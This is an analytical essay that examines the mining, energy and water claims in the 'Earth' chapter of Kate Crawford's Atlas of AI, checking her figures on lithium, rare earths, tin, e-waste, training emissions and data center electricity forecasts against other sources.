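# Mining, energy and the material earth in Kate Crawford's Atlas of AI

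## What the "Earth" chapter argues and where it came from

In *Atlas of AI*, Kate Crawford (2021) describes artificial intelligence as an extractive industry that takes from the earth and from people and leaves others with much of the damage. The first chapter, "Earth", deals with minerals, energy and water. Crawford is an Australian scholar. When the book came out, she was a senior principal researcher at Microsoft Research, a professor at the University of Southern California and a visiting chair at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, according to MIT Technology Review (2021). She and Meredith Whittaker founded the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, in 2017. Microsoft is one of the companies whose energy use the chapter criticizes.

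After "Earth", Crawford applies the idea of extraction to labor, in a chapter on warehouse staff and the pieceworkers who label data. She then applies it to data itself, the photographs, emails and recordings that companies gather to train their models. Later chapters cover classification, emotion recognition and the state. Crawford's website lists environmental damage first among the harms the book describes, ahead of inequality and undemocratic government.

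### One speaker, from ore to dump

The chapter grew out of a drawing Crawford made with Vladan Joler, a professor at the University of Novi Sad in Serbia whom she had met at a conference on voice-controlled AI. They began working together in 2016, trying to sketch what it takes to make an Amazon Echo work. The Echo is a small speaker that passes spoken requests to Alexa, a program in Amazon's data centers (buildings full of computers that store data and run software for remote users). Crawford told MIT Technology Review that the sketch kept leading to questions about where the chips came from, where the smelters and mines were, and where the dead devices ended up. Answering those questions took two years.

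Crawford and Joler published the result in September 2018 as *Anatomy of an AI System*, a large diagram with an essay in 21 parts. From left to right, the diagram follows the materials in a single Amazon Echo from the earth's crust through mining, smelting, assembly and shipping to someone's home, then to the waste dump and back into the crust. From top to bottom, it goes from the person talking to the device, whose recorded questions help Amazon improve Alexa, to the store of human knowledge used to train AI models.

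Each stage of production appears as a triangle, adapted from Marx, that joins the workers, the materials they work on and the product they make. The product of one triangle becomes the raw material of the next. A scale down the left side shows incomes. According to Amnesty International, a cobalt miner in Congo earns about a dollar a day. Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, gained an average of $275 million a day in the first five months of 2018. The miner would need more than 700,000 years to earn what Bezos gained in one of those days.

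A single smart speaker is a convenient subject because it has a clear boundary. Nobody would build an Echo without Alexa, so it is fair to attribute everything that goes into the device to AI. Even then, the essay contains no total for the ore, electricity or waste behind one Echo, and Crawford and Joler call a full accounting "almost impossible".

Long stretches of the essay reappear in "Earth", often nearly word for word, including the passages on tin divers in Indonesia, rare earth waste, container ships, and the four years Intel needed to understand its supply chain. The figure for Intel's suppliers changed from more than 19,000 to more than 16,000, and the figure for a sailor's usual time at sea from nine or ten months to almost six. Crawford dropped the triangles and the income scale. She added her journeys in Nevada and Utah, a history of San Francisco's mining wealth, an account of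 the minerals trade that financed war in Congo, and most of the material on data centers' use of electricity and water.

Crawford wanted to extend the analysis of the Amazon Echo to the entire industry, which also removed the clear boundary that a single device had provided. An industry-wide account has to include materials with many kinds of buyers, such as lithium. This raises the question of AI's share, or how much of a material's use, or of a harm, can be traced to AI rather than to other uses.

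### The argument, step by step

Crawford starts from the point that chips, batteries, cables and cooling systems need minerals, energy or water, which the word "cloud" makes easy to forget. She writes that the cloud is "made of rocks and lithium brine and crude oil". Nobody seriously disputes this, and Crawford applies it beyond AI, noting that the same batteries keep banking, retail and stock trading running.

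Part of this argument comes from the media theorist Jussi Parikka. In Crawford's paraphrase, his *A Geology of Media* proposes that we think of media as extensions of the earth, rather than of the human senses, as Marshall McLuhan did. On this view, a phone is geological material put to brief use, since its ingredients took billions of years to form and the average phone lasts less than five years.

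The chapter then describes environmental damage. Refining rare earths leaves acid and radioactive residue, tin mining tears up forests and reefs, and the coal plants that supply many data centers emit carbon dioxide. This is the most concrete part of the chapter, with named places and reports of what mining has done to them.

Crawford then argues that the damage falls on people other than those who profit. Her model is nineteenth-century San Francisco, which grew rich on mines far enough away for its residents to forget about them. She also counts people "not yet born" among those harmed.

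Crawford concludes that an account of AI is incomplete if it leaves all this out. She is criticizing purely technical descriptions, such as those of a neural network's layers, or the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in which an ideal agent takes the best possible action in a situation. In the book's introduction, she objects that focusing only on technique makes continual technical progress look like the only thing that matters and ignores the harm computation does to a planet under strain.

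Read modestly, this conclusion is hard to dispute, because a description that omits a real harm is incomplete, however small the harm. But the same is true of a description of banking or television. Crawford also makes a stronger claim, that "AI extracts far more from us and the planet than is widely known". "Far more" is a claim about amounts, and nobody can test it without at least a rough idea of AI's share of each harm.

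Crawford's definition of AI partly answers this. She uses the term for a "massive industrial formation that includes politics, labor, culture, and capital", and says openly that its breadth lets her consider everything from household speakers to the biggest companies in the world. That definition covers the car batteries, telegraph cables and cargo ships in "Earth", but it also makes "AI" almost another name for large-scale computing and the trade that serves it. A harm attributed to AI in this sense might continue almost unchanged if every company switched off its AI models tomorrow.

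### Extraction and external cost

Crawford uses "extraction" to mean taking minerals, energy, labor or data while others bear much of the burden. She writes of a "new extractivism" of data mining that includes the old kind and drives more of it. She credits the term to Sandro Mezzadra and Brett Neilson, who use it for the relation between different kinds of extraction in present-day capitalism.

Part of extraction is what economists call an external cost, a harm from producing something that other people bear and the price leaves out. The buyer of a ton of tin pays for the diver's time but not for the dead reef. Crawford uses the term when discussing cargo shipping, and elsewhere writes of "true", "real" or "hidden" costs. A tax or a cleanup bill can in principle put an external cost back into the price, but the idea of extraction also includes a complaint about who decides and who profits,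 which a correct price would not settle.

Crawford writes that, since antiquity, mining has been profitable only because it does not have to account for its true costs. For example, a mine that spends $80 extracting ore and sells it for $100 could fully compensate its neighbors for $10 of damage and still make money, but it could not do so for $30 of damage. Crawford claims that mining as a whole does more damage than its profits could cover, but she gives no figures to support this.

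Crawford writes that in 1555 Georgius Agricola, the father of mineralogy, observed that there is clearly "greater detriment from mining than the value of the metals". The line comes from *De re metallica*, a treatise on mining whose first Latin edition came out in 1556, but Agricola is reporting the case made by mining's opponents there, not giving his own opinion. They say that mines ruin fields and vineyards, smelters use up the woods, the birds and beasts vanish with the trees, and the water from washing ore poisons the streams and kills the fish. The sentence Crawford quotes closes this list, and the full sentence begins "Thus it is said". In her endnote, she cites a modern history, Gray Brechin's *Imperial San Francisco*, rather than Agricola.

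Agricola answers these complaints by arguing that miners do little or no harm to fields because they dig mostly in barren mountains and gloomy valleys. He adds that farmers can sow grain where the woods stood, and that people can use the metals to buy birds, beasts and fish from elsewhere. Crawford therefore can't cite him as an authority against mining, though this hardly weakens her point. In one respect the full passage supports her better than the extract, because Agricola doesn't deny that washing ore poisons the streams and replies only that people can buy fish. That is a good reply if the people who lost the fish have the money, but Crawford argues that they usually don't.

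### Where Crawford went, and what a map can measure

Crawford uses the atlas as a method as well as a title. She describes an atlas as a collection of disparate maps at different scales, as much a subjective and political work as a scientific one. She calls the book "a partial account" and says its focus skews toward the AI industry in the West. The sociologist David Beer, in *AI as extraction*, points out that the phrase "extractive industry" makes location a key part of the analysis. Crawford told MIT Technology Review that she tied the book to specific places to get away from debates about algorithms that seem detached from any place.

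Crawford visited fewer of those places than the chapter's range suggests. In "Earth" she describes trips to Silver Peak, a lithium-mining town in Nevada, to the nearby ruins of the gold town of Blair, and to a hillside in Utah, where she saw a National Security Agency data center from the outside. She relies on other writers for the more distant sites. Her endnotes cite press accounts, one of them by the writer Tim Maughan, for the waste lake at Baotou in Inner Mongolia, the journalists Kate Hodal and Cam Simpson for the tin islands of Indonesia, and mostly news reports for Congo. Her one sentence on the Salar, Bolivia's great salt flat, has no note.

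Crawford does not always distinguish what she saw from what others reported. She writes that "we'll traverse" Indonesia, China and Mongolia, and that the lake at Baotou "reeks of sulfur", in the same present tense as her scenes in Nevada. MIT Technology Review introduced its interview with her by saying she takes readers on a journey that begins at the mines for rare earth elements, but the only working mine she describes visiting produces lithium, which is not a rare earth. Other people's reporting can be good evidence, but Crawford's own observation supports only the American part of her worldwide argument.

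Toward the end of the chapter, Crawford says she wants to connect several of these systems and understand how they work in relation to each other, rather than make them transparent. She considers transparency impractical because many of the industries involved conceal the continuing harm they cause, intellectual property law obscures more, and the logistics are too complex for anyone to see in full. In the introduction, she calls complete transparency an impossible goal because AI has no single black box to open.

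A method like this can establish a link between data centers, which keep lithium batteries for backup power, and lithium extraction, such as the brine pumping at Silver Peak. It can also show how the pumping changes the look of the valley, what kind of harm occurs and who lives near it. One well-documented site is enough to refute the claim that computing has no physical impact.

Crawford's site visits cannot show how much of the damage at a mine is due to AI. A visitor at the edge of the ponds cannot see how many tons leave or who buys them, and Crawford does not follow any shipment from Silver Peak to a data center. She also picked her handful of sites because they are telling, so readers cannot judge from them how typical they are. A rough estimate of AI's share of the damage at a mine would multiply the total damage by the fraction of the mine's output that ends up in AI equipment, and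 that fraction has to come from trade and industry statistics.

Most of the numbers in "Earth" come from other people's work, and one of them fails a simple arithmetic check. Crawford writes that a mature tree yielded around eleven ounces of gutta-percha, a latex that Victorian engineers used to insulate undersea telegraph cables. She also writes that the first transatlantic cable required about 250 tons, and that a single ton took around 900,000 trees. At eleven ounces a tree, a ton takes about 3,000 trees, so her figure is about three hundred times too high. The 900,000 is close to what the whole cable would have needed, so it probably refers to the cable. The trade did strip the forests of Malaya and Singapore, but the mistake greatly overstates the number of trees behind each ton. It was already in the 2018 essay, which cites page 574 of an article by the historian John Tully. The book's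 endnote is also wrong, because it cites page 574 of *The Costs of Connection*, a different work that Crawford cites in the previous note.

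## Lithium, rare earths and electronic waste

Crawford begins and ends "Earth" at Silver Peak, a town of about 125 people in Nevada's Clayton Valley. The groundwater there contains lithium, a metal used in rechargeable batteries, and she calls the town a place "where the stuff of AI is made". She gives lithium more space than any other mineral, so it is a good starting point for asking how much of the damage from mining AI is responsible for.

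### Silver Peak

At the Silver Peak lithium mine, wells pump brine from beneath a dry lake bed into wide, shallow ponds, where the sun evaporates the water. The Bureau of Land Management, which manages the public land there, describes the process in its *Silver Peak Lithium Operation Expansion Project Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (2025). As the brine thickens, sodium and potassium salts settle out. Workers then add lime to remove magnesium, which leaves a sludge that stays on the site. The remaining brine passes through a series of smaller ponds until it is concentrated enough for the plant, which turns it into lithium carbonate. Evaporation typically takes 18 to 24 months and recovers only 40 to 60 percent of the lithium in the brine, according to the Mojave Project's *Lithium and the New Green Extractionism*.

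Albemarle, the chemical company that owns the mine, has the right to pump 20,000 acre-feet of brine a year, or about 6.5 billion gallons. According to the Bureau of Land Management, this is the valley's entire perennial yield, the amount of groundwater people can pump each year without depleting the basin. Albemarle is still repairing and drilling wells to reach that limit. The mine produces about 6,000 metric tons of lithium carbonate a year, so it uses at most 1.1 million gallons of brine per ton. The Mojave Project puts the figure for Chile's Atacama desert at more than 500,000 gallons of brine and fresh water combined per ton, of which 95 percent evaporates.

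The brine is undrinkable, so a gallon of it is not equivalent to a gallon of tap water. But pumping it can draw down connected freshwater aquifers nearby or let salt water into them. The ground at Silver Peak has also sunk in places, and Albemarle plans to fence off the larger hollows when the mine closes. Crawford gives no figures for the mine's water use, though they would have helped her case.

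She reports that Albemarle bought the previous owner, Rockwood, in 2014. By then Rockwood had built two ponds covering about 900 acres, mostly on public land, without federal authorization. The Bureau of Land Management has since approved the ponds retroactively, along with an expansion that brings the site to 8,058 acres (*BLM approves Silver Peak lithium mine expansion*). Permitting ended on February 27, 2026, according to the federal record *Silver Peak Lithium Mine*. The draft review did not assess environmental justice or the social cost of the mine's greenhouse gases, because the administration had dropped the requirement to consider them. In that respect, the official account of the mine's effects is less complete than it was when Crawford wrote.

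*New Lithium Operation Opens In America For The First Time* (Kantor, 2026) reports that Silver Peak was still the only operating lithium mine in the United States in October 2026. Element3, a Texas company, has started extracting lithium, but from oilfield wastewater rather than a mine. Crawford predicts that Silver Peak will "soon" be a ghost town, though she notes that the mine could last forty years by the most optimistic estimate. The Bureau of Land Management expects it to last at least another thirty years.

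The mine matters much less to the world's supply than its role in the chapter suggests. Its yearly output contains about 1,100 tons of lithium, compared with the 180,000 tons that mines produced worldwide in 2023. Crawford is right that controlling Silver Peak would mean controlling the domestic supply, but the American share of world production is under 2 percent, according to Albemarle's *Silver Peak facility*. In January 2021, shortly before the book came out, Albemarle announced plans to double the mine's output by 2025 (Fastmarkets, *Albemarle announces expansion plans at Nevada lithium extraction site*, 2021), though even the doubled output would be a small part of the world total.

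It is also unclear how much of this lithium goes into computers. The plant makes technical-grade carbonate, which is less pure than the grade battery makers usually need. A federal announcement carried by Mining Connection lists batteries among its uses, along with cement, tile, steel, welding and life-saving equipment for NASA and the Navy.

### The Salar de Uyuni

Crawford names one other lithium site, the Salar de Uyuni, a vast salt flat in southwest Bolivia. She and Vladan Joler described it at length in their 2018 essay on the Amazon Echo, which includes an Aymara legend in which a grieving volcano's tears and breast milk form the salt lake. "Earth" mentions it in only part of one sentence, as the richest lithium site in the world and a source of political tension.

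The essay also put 50 to 70 percent of the world's lithium reserves in the Salar, a figure that was far too high and that Crawford left out of the book. According to the Mojave Project, Argentina, Bolivia and Chile combined hold a little over 53 percent of the world's lithium resources. Reserves are only the part of resources that companies could profitably mine now.

Crawford lists the Salar among the places without whose minerals "contemporary computation simply does not work". That cannot be true of the Salar, because Bolivia has nationalized its lithium but produced very little of it, and the world's computers have run without Bolivian lithium. The Salar is better evidence of what mining might do in future than of the harm AI has already caused.

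Crawford also says that the minerals used in computing are in "increasingly short supply". For lithium, this confuses the amount in the ground with the amount mines are ready to deliver. The world has about 98 million tons of known lithium resources, more than 500 times what mines produced in 2023. Demand could grow many times over, and much of that lithium may never be worth extracting, but the immediate limits are investment, permits and local opposition. Crawford cites a US Geological Survey list of 23 high-risk minerals, but the risk in question is that manufacturers lose access to a mineral, which can be high even when there is plenty of it underground.

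### How much lithium is in a Tesla

Crawford writes that each Tesla Model S needs about 138 pounds (63 kilograms) of lithium for its battery, while the 2018 essay gave about seven kilograms per Tesla. Her source for the larger number, Electrek's *Breakdown of raw materials in Tesla's batteries and possible bottlenecks*, gives 63 kilograms "of lithium" for a car with a 70-kilowatt-hour battery. But this is almost certainly the weight of lithium carbonate, the compound the industry uses as its standard unit.

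The number also appears in a passage from the bank Goldman Sachs that EVANNEX, a seller of Tesla accessories, quotes in *Goldman Sachs*. The bank wrote that a phone battery uses 5 to 7 grams of lithium carbonate equivalent and a Tesla Model S uses 63 kilograms, as much as 10,000 phones. The comparison works if both figures are for carbonate. If the 63 kilograms were pure lithium, the car would match around 50,000 phones.

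Lithium carbonate, Li₂CO₃, has a molecular weight of 73.9, of which its two lithium atoms make up 13.9. The carbonate therefore weighs 5.3 times as much as the lithium in it, and 63 kilograms of carbonate contain about 12 kilograms of lithium, or 26 pounds. This makes Crawford's figure more than five times too high. *Global Lithium Requirements of Select U.S. BEV Manufacturers*, from the energy research group EPRINC, gives nearly the same result, with roughly 11 kilograms of lithium per electric car. The earlier essay's figure of seven kilograms was somewhat low for a Model S, but much closer.

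Her figure for phones looks wrong too. She gives three-tenths of an ounce of lithium, or about 8.5 grams, but Goldman's range for lithium carbonate works out to about one gram of lithium per phone.

Crawford also writes that Tesla uses more than 28,000 tons of lithium hydroxide a year, "half of the planet's total consumption". That may have been half of the hydroxide, but it was far less than half of all lithium, because battery makers also buy other lithium compounds. EPRINC estimates that Tesla needed just over 11 percent of world lithium production in 2024, when it sold 1.8 million cars.

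### Rare earths and tin

The rare earths are seventeen metals that manufacturers use, often in tiny amounts, in magnets, screens, lasers and fiber-optic equipment. Crawford points out that many of them are fairly common. Extracting them from the ore and separating them from one another is the difficult part, and it causes most of the pollution.

The rare earths at Bayan Obo in Inner Mongolia are locked inside hard minerals. Plants break these down by heating the crushed ore with sulfuric acid, then dissolve and separate the metals. The ore also contains radioactive thorium, which ends up in the waste. Some of the waste, called tailings, goes to the lake at Baotou, which Crawford describes as more than five and a half miles across and holding over 180 million tons of powder. Bayan Obo is also a large iron mine that supplies Baotou's steelworks, so the lake is partly a byproduct of steel, which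 Crawford doesn't mention.

In Jiangxi, in southern China, the rare earths cling loosely to clay, and miners wash them out with a solution of ammonium salts, which then pollutes the streams. Crawford quotes the writer David Abraham, who says that only 0.2 percent of the clay is rare earths. At that rate, each ton of rare earths requires 500 tons of clay. She adds an estimate from the Chinese Society of Rare Earths that refining one ton produces 75,000 liters of acidic water and a ton of radioactive residue. In the 2018 essay, this estimate was for rare earths in general, but in the book she writes "these rare earth elements", which makes it sound like a measurement from Jiangxi.

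Crawford also states that China "supplies 95 percent" of the world's rare earths. The 2018 essay gave the same percentage for 2009, so the book presents an old figure as current. By 2024, China's share of mining had fallen to about 70 percent, after mines opened or expanded in the United States, Australia and Myanmar. It still did around 90 percent of the refining, the stage that uses most of the acid. Crawford's larger point, which she takes from Tim Maughan, is that China dominates the trade because it has been willing to accept the pollution, and this holds up better than the 95 percent figure.

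Tin has the clearest link to electronics of the metals in the chapter. Crawford says it goes into semiconductors, but its main use in electronics is solder, the metal that joins chips to circuit boards. She follows it from the Indonesian islands of Bangka and Belitung, where unlicensed divers suck ore from the seabed. Middlemen mix their ore with ore from legal mines and sell it to companies such as the state-owned PT Timah. PT Timah supplies Samsung directly, and also supplies solder makers whose customers include Sony, LG and Foxconn. This supply chain connects damaged reefs to finished devices, but cars, televisions and washing machines need solder too, and AI equipment accounts for only part of the demand.

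### AI's share

Most of the chapter's account of lithium is about cars, which is the obvious objection to it. After a sentence on phones, Crawford discusses Tesla's batteries, its factory and the environmental harm of electric driving before returning to computing. According to the Mojave Project, nearly 90 percent of the lithium used in 2023 went into batteries, but that includes batteries for cars, power grids and gadgets of all kinds.

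Crawford lists phones, laptops, home assistants and backup power for data centers as computing's own uses of lithium. People buy roughly 1.2 billion smartphones a year. At Goldman's upper figure of seven grams of lithium carbonate per phone, these need about 8,400 tons. That is less than 1 percent of world production, and very little of it is due to AI, since people would buy phones without it.

Backup batteries in a data center usually have to last only a few minutes, until the diesel generators start. If the world had 100 gigawatts of data centers, each with ten minutes of lithium backup, they would need 16.7 million kilowatt-hours of batteries. At 0.9 kilograms of lithium carbonate per kilowatt-hour, the rate implied by the Model S figure, those batteries would require about 15,000 tons of carbonate.

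| Lithium carbonate equivalent | Metric tons |
|---|---|
| Silver Peak, one year's output | 6,000 |
| New smartphones, one year | 8,400 |
| Ten minutes of backup for 100 gigawatts of data centers, installed once | 15,000 |
| Tesla's cars, 2024 (EPRINC) | 113,600 |
| World production, 2023 (from the Mojave Project's figure) | 958,000 |

On these assumptions, equipping every data center would take about 13 percent of what Tesla used in 2024, and operators would spread the purchase over several years. Not all of those data centers run AI.

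The result depends heavily on the assumption of ten minutes of storage. If operators installed four hours of storage, to run on solar power after dark or to make up for a weak grid connection, they would need 360,000 tons, more than a third of a year's world production. So AI has been a minor cause of lithium mining, but it could become a significant one if data centers start to rely on large batteries.

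Writers who followed Crawford have sometimes blamed computing for mining that mainly serves cars. In *RARE/EARTH* (2025), the sociologist Alondra Nelson cites *Atlas of AI* and describes Nevada's lithium lands as serving "distant computational needs". Yet Thacker Pass, one of the biggest projects there, is being developed to supply General Motors.

Nelson has a stronger case with copper, which data centers need for power networks, circuit boards and cooling. She reports that a single large data center takes more than 1,000 tons, and that AI data centers will require an additional million tons by 2030. Mines produce around 23 million tons of copper a year, so even if the million tons were an annual figure, it would be about 4 percent of the total. That would add noticeably to demand, but construction, power grids and appliances would still use far more. She also says the chip industry depends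 on gallium, germanium and indium. The world produces little of these metals, so a modest increase in demand from AI could matter much more for them than for copper.

In a 2025 opinion video for the New York Times, summarized in Briefly's *A.I.'s Environmental Impact Will Threaten Its Own Supply Chain*, the main mineral Crawford discusses is quartz from Spruce Pine, North Carolina. A quarry area of about five square miles there produces as much as 90 percent of the world's high-purity quartz. Manufacturers make it into crucibles, the pots in which they melt silicon to grow the crystals that become chips. Little of the quartz ends up in the chips, but they are very hard to make without it.

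Spruce Pine is a better example than Silver Peak because every advanced AI chip depends on this step. But it doesn't isolate AI's share, since the same kind of crucible produces silicon for phones, cars and solar panels. The video also argues that extreme weather and pressure on resources could cut off AI's own supplies, which is a different argument from the book's. That argument depends on how few places produce the quartz, so it can be right even if AI uses only a small part of the supply.

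### Where the equipment ends up

Crawford says little in "Earth" about electronic waste. She writes that discarded devices end up buried in dumps in countries such as Ghana and Pakistan, and gives no source. Some do, but other old devices go to recyclers or local landfills, or stay in people's homes. She also says that worn-out batteries are "discarded as waste", without mentioning that recyclers can recover metals from them.

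Crawford is mostly writing about phones and home speakers. The servers that run AI are a separate problem that barely existed when she was writing. In 2024, researchers projected that generative AI would produce a total of 1.2 to 5 million tons of e-waste from 2020 to 2030. The world threw away about 62 million tons of electronics in 2022, so even the high estimate averages less than 1 percent of that amount per year. But AI companies have since bought equipment very quickly, and most of it is too new to have been thrown away.

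How soon hardware becomes waste depends on how long the chips last. Crawford said in 2026 that AI chips are replaced after three to four years, which is shorter than the lifetimes companies use in their accounts. In 2023, Google's parent, Alphabet, began spreading the cost of its servers over six years. In 2025, Amazon cut the period for some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. These accounting estimates don't show when servers are actually removed, but Amazon's change fits Crawford's claim that AI is shortening the life of hardware.

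A company that replaces its servers every three years retires twice as many as one of the same size that keeps them for six. But a chip replaced after three years is not necessarily waste, because one that is no longer good enough for training the newest models can still do lighter work or be sold to another buyer.

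## Electricity, carbon and water

A running chip turns nearly all the electricity it draws into heat. The data center uses more electricity to remove that heat with fans, pumps and chillers. Many data centers also cool their servers by evaporating water, which then goes into the air instead of back to the local supply. The carbon emissions depend on which power plants supply the electricity. Coal plants emit far more carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour than gas plants, while wind turbines and nuclear reactors emit almost none as they run.

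### Calculating the emissions

Multiplying three numbers gives a rough estimate:

emissions = energy used by the computers × building overhead × carbon per unit of electricity

A data center's overhead is its total electricity use divided by the part that reaches the computers. At an overhead of 1.5, cooling and other equipment use half a unit of electricity for every unit the computers use.

Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019), in *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, applied this method to several language-processing models. One was Transformer (big), a translation model trained on eight graphics chips for 84 hours. Drawing an estimated 1,515 watts, the machine used 127 kilowatt-hours. Multiplying by 1.58 to account for overhead gives 201 kilowatt-hours. At the US average of 0.954 pounds of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, the training emitted 192 pounds.

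The energy a training run uses can vary greatly with the equipment. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) measured a higher power draw for the same kind of chip and estimated that the same training run would use 316 kilowatt-hours in an average American data center, but only 40 on Google's own chips in its Iowa data center.

The carbon emissions from data centers' electricity also depend on location. Dominici (2026), in *The Hidden Energy and Carbon Footprint of the Data Centers Powering AI*, reports that electricity for data centers in Wyoming produces more than twice as much carbon per unit as it does in Oregon.

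Companies can also choose how to count the carbon. Crawford is skeptical of Apple's and Google's claims to be carbon neutral because they rely on buying credits. Patterson and colleagues explain that, under the usual accounting rules, a company can offset electricity it uses in Georgia in July by buying clean energy in Montana in November. It can then report no emissions from its electricity even if gas plants power its servers overnight. Google now plans with a stricter method, which counts only clean energy from the same grid in the same hour.

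### The 660,000-pound language model

Crawford's main evidence on training comes from a paper by Strubell and colleagues. She says "only a single NLP [natural language processing] model" emitted over 660,000 pounds of carbon dioxide, as much as five cars emit in their lifetimes. The paper's figure is 626,155 pounds, which is closer to five times its estimate of 126,000 pounds for a car. The 660,000 may come from a nearby column in the paper's table, which lists the electricity used as 656,347 kilowatt-hours.

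A more serious problem is that the figure is for a search over thousands of models. The table gives 192 pounds for training Transformer (big) once and 626,155 pounds for a "neural architecture search", in which a program tries many designs to find a better one. Researchers at Google had run this search, covering about 15,000 candidate designs and 979 million training steps. Strubell and colleagues estimated its emissions without rerunning it. They assumed that each step took as long as a step of training Transformer (big), which gave a total of 274,120 hours on eight chips.

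Patterson and colleagues, who included the researchers behind the search, found that this assumption was wrong. To save time, the search had used a smaller model and given it an eighth as much data at each step. Correcting for this cuts the estimate from 284 metric tons to 15.2. The search had also run on Google's more efficient chips, in a building with an overhead of 1.10, which lowers the estimate to 3.2 metric tons, or about 7,100 pounds, 88 times less than the original. None of the reduction came from cleaner electricity, because the search ran in Georgia, where the grid was slightly dirtier than the US average.

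Most of these authors worked for Google, which had an interest in a lower estimate. But they show each step of the calculation and thank Strubell for suggestions on the paper. They add that developers don't repeat such a search for every model. Google reused the resulting design for its Meena chatbot, which they estimate saved 48.5 metric tons of emissions, about fifteen times what the search had produced.

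The correction came out in April 2021, too late for the book to include, though the 2019 table already listed training a model separately from searching for one. Crawford adds that the researchers considered their figure an optimistic baseline, but it was far too high for the search.

Crawford's broader concern about the growth of training is better supported. Patterson and colleagues estimate that training GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, emitted 552 metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, or about 1.2 million pounds. This is nearly twice the amount Crawford claimed for a different language model.

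Strubell and colleagues also had better evidence for the emissions from developing a model, which the figure for a single training run leaves out. Their own records showed that developing one of their models took 4,789 training jobs over about six months. They estimated that this emitted 78,468 pounds of carbon dioxide, compared with 39 pounds for training the model once.

Crawford's complaint about corporate secrecy is fair too. Outsiders made the mistake because they had to reconstruct the energy use of a Google project from details scattered through a technical paper, which is why Patterson and colleagues call for researchers to publish their energy use.

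Still, GPT-3's 552 metric tons is only about what a passenger jet emits in three round trips between San Francisco and New York. Training the four large Google models in the same study took less than 0.005 percent of the electricity Google uses in a year. Figures for single models aren't enough to determine whether AI as a whole has a large effect on the climate.

### Two forecasts

Crawford cites two industry-wide forecasts. Lotfi Belkhir and Ahmed Elmeligi estimated that the tech sector would produce 14 percent of global greenhouse emissions by 2040, and "a team in Sweden" predicted that data centers' electricity use would grow about fifteenfold by 2030.

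The second forecast matches the middle scenario of a 2015 paper coauthored by Anders Andrae, who works at Huawei's research center in Sweden. In that scenario, data centers' electricity use rises from 196 terawatt-hours in 2010 to 2,967 in 2030. (A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours.) Andrae has since lowered the predictions, according to Data Center Dynamics, but people keep quoting the old ones out of context.

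The best current figures come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that publishes energy statistics and forecasts. Its *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts data center electricity use at 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 and projects 950 for 2030, around 3 percent of the world's electricity. The table adds figures from an earlier IEA overview and from Scientific American's *Data Centers Will Use Twice as Much Energy by 2030*, which reports on the agency's 2025 study. The methods behind the figures differ somewhat.

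| Year | Electricity used by data centers worldwide (terawatt-hours) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 200 | IEA |
| 2022 | 240–340 | IEA |
| 2024 | 415 | Scientific American |
| 2025 | 485 | IEA |
| 2030 (current projection) | 950 | IEA |
| 2030 (2015 forecast) | 2,967, with a range of 1,137 to 7,993 | Andrae |

The current projection for 2030 is less than a third of the forecast Crawford cited, and below even Andrae's best case. There was already reason to doubt the forecast when she was writing. A 2020 study in *Science*, which Patterson and colleagues cite, found that data centers' energy use had risen only 6 percent since 2010, while their computing capacity had risen 550 percent. Crawford acknowledges the industry's efforts to save energy but doesn't mention how well they had worked.

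Optimistic forecasts were also wrong. One from that period projected that data centers would use about 210 terawatt-hours in 2023, well below what they actually used. In the United States, their share of electricity demand rose from 1.9 percent in 2018 to 4.4 percent, according to *AI's Energy Impact Is Still Small* (Samaras, Strubell and Krishnan, 2025).

The forecast that the tech sector will produce 14 percent of global emissions by 2040 can't be tested yet, but it looks very unlikely. The IEA expects data centers to emit about 350 million metric tons of carbon dioxide in 2035, roughly 1 percent of what the world emits now. For the sector to reach 14 percent, the rest of it would have to emit more than ten times as much as data centers.

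Crawford also writes that computing's carbon footprint has matched aviation's at its peak. The IEA's projection implies that data centers now emit around 175 million metric tons a year, while air travel emitted 940 million in 2018. Her claim could be true only if it also covers phones, personal computers and networks, most of which have little to do with AI.

Her figures for China are also doubtful. The Greenpeace report she cites estimated that the country's data centers used 161 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2018. The *Science* study estimated that data centers worldwide used about 205 that year. If both were right, China would have used nearly four fifths of the total, so at least one of the estimates must be far off.

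### How much of this is AI

Data centers handle email, video, banking and other online services as well as AI. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026), a presentation for the IEA, projects that electricity use by data centers built for AI will triple between 2025 and 2030, while use by conventional ones will grow 40 percent.

Together with the totals for those years, these growth rates imply that AI data centers used about 170 terawatt-hours in 2025 and will use about 510 in 2030. Their share of data center electricity use would rise from roughly a third to just over half. These figures only approximate AI's share, since some AI runs in conventional data centers and the growth rates are rounded. But AI clearly accounts for most of the recent growth. The IEA reports that electricity use rose 50 percent in AI-focused data centers in 2025, compared with 17 percent in all data centers.

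In a conversation at Harvard in spring 2026, published in Harvard Design Magazine's *Minimal Viable Project Architecture*, Crawford cited the IEA as saying that in two years AI would use as much energy as Japan. Scientific American reports that the IEA compared Japan's electricity use with the projected use of all data centers in 2030. AI data centers alone would use a little over half that amount. Japan's total energy use is also much higher than its electricity use, because the country burns a lot of fuel in cars, factories and homes.

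The "two years" may come from an older forecast, published in 2024, of demand in 2026. Open Legal Blog Archive's *The IEA Electricity 2024* (2024) quotes the agency as saying that demand from data centers, AI and cryptocurrencies could double by 2026, from 460 terawatt-hours in 2022. That would have brought it close to Japan's electricity demand.

Crawford also cited a Bloomberg investigation for the claim that generative AI will use as much energy as India by 2030. India uses more electricity than Japan, so this would exceed the IEA's projection for all the world's data centers combined.

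The climate effect of this growth depends on where the electricity comes from. Dominici and colleagues used satellite images to check the locations of 403 of the largest American data centers, then linked each one to the power plants on its regional grid. They estimate that these facilities used 68 to 99 terawatt-hours between May 2024 and April 2025 and emitted about 25.7 million metric tons of carbon dioxide, roughly as much as Denmark. Fossil fuels supplied 54 percent of the electricity. The data centers also run ordinary cloud services, so these totals too are an upper limit on AI's share.

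Some developers are building their own gas plants because connecting to the grid takes too long. The IEA expects such plants to supply 15 to 27 gigawatts to data centers by 2030. At Harvard, Crawford described gas turbines in South Memphis that power a data center belonging to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. She said they emit nitrogen oxides and formaldehyde in a historically Black community that already has very high rates of childhood asthma. Carbon calculations leave out this kind of pollution, which can seriously harm the neighbors even if AI's share of global emissions is small.

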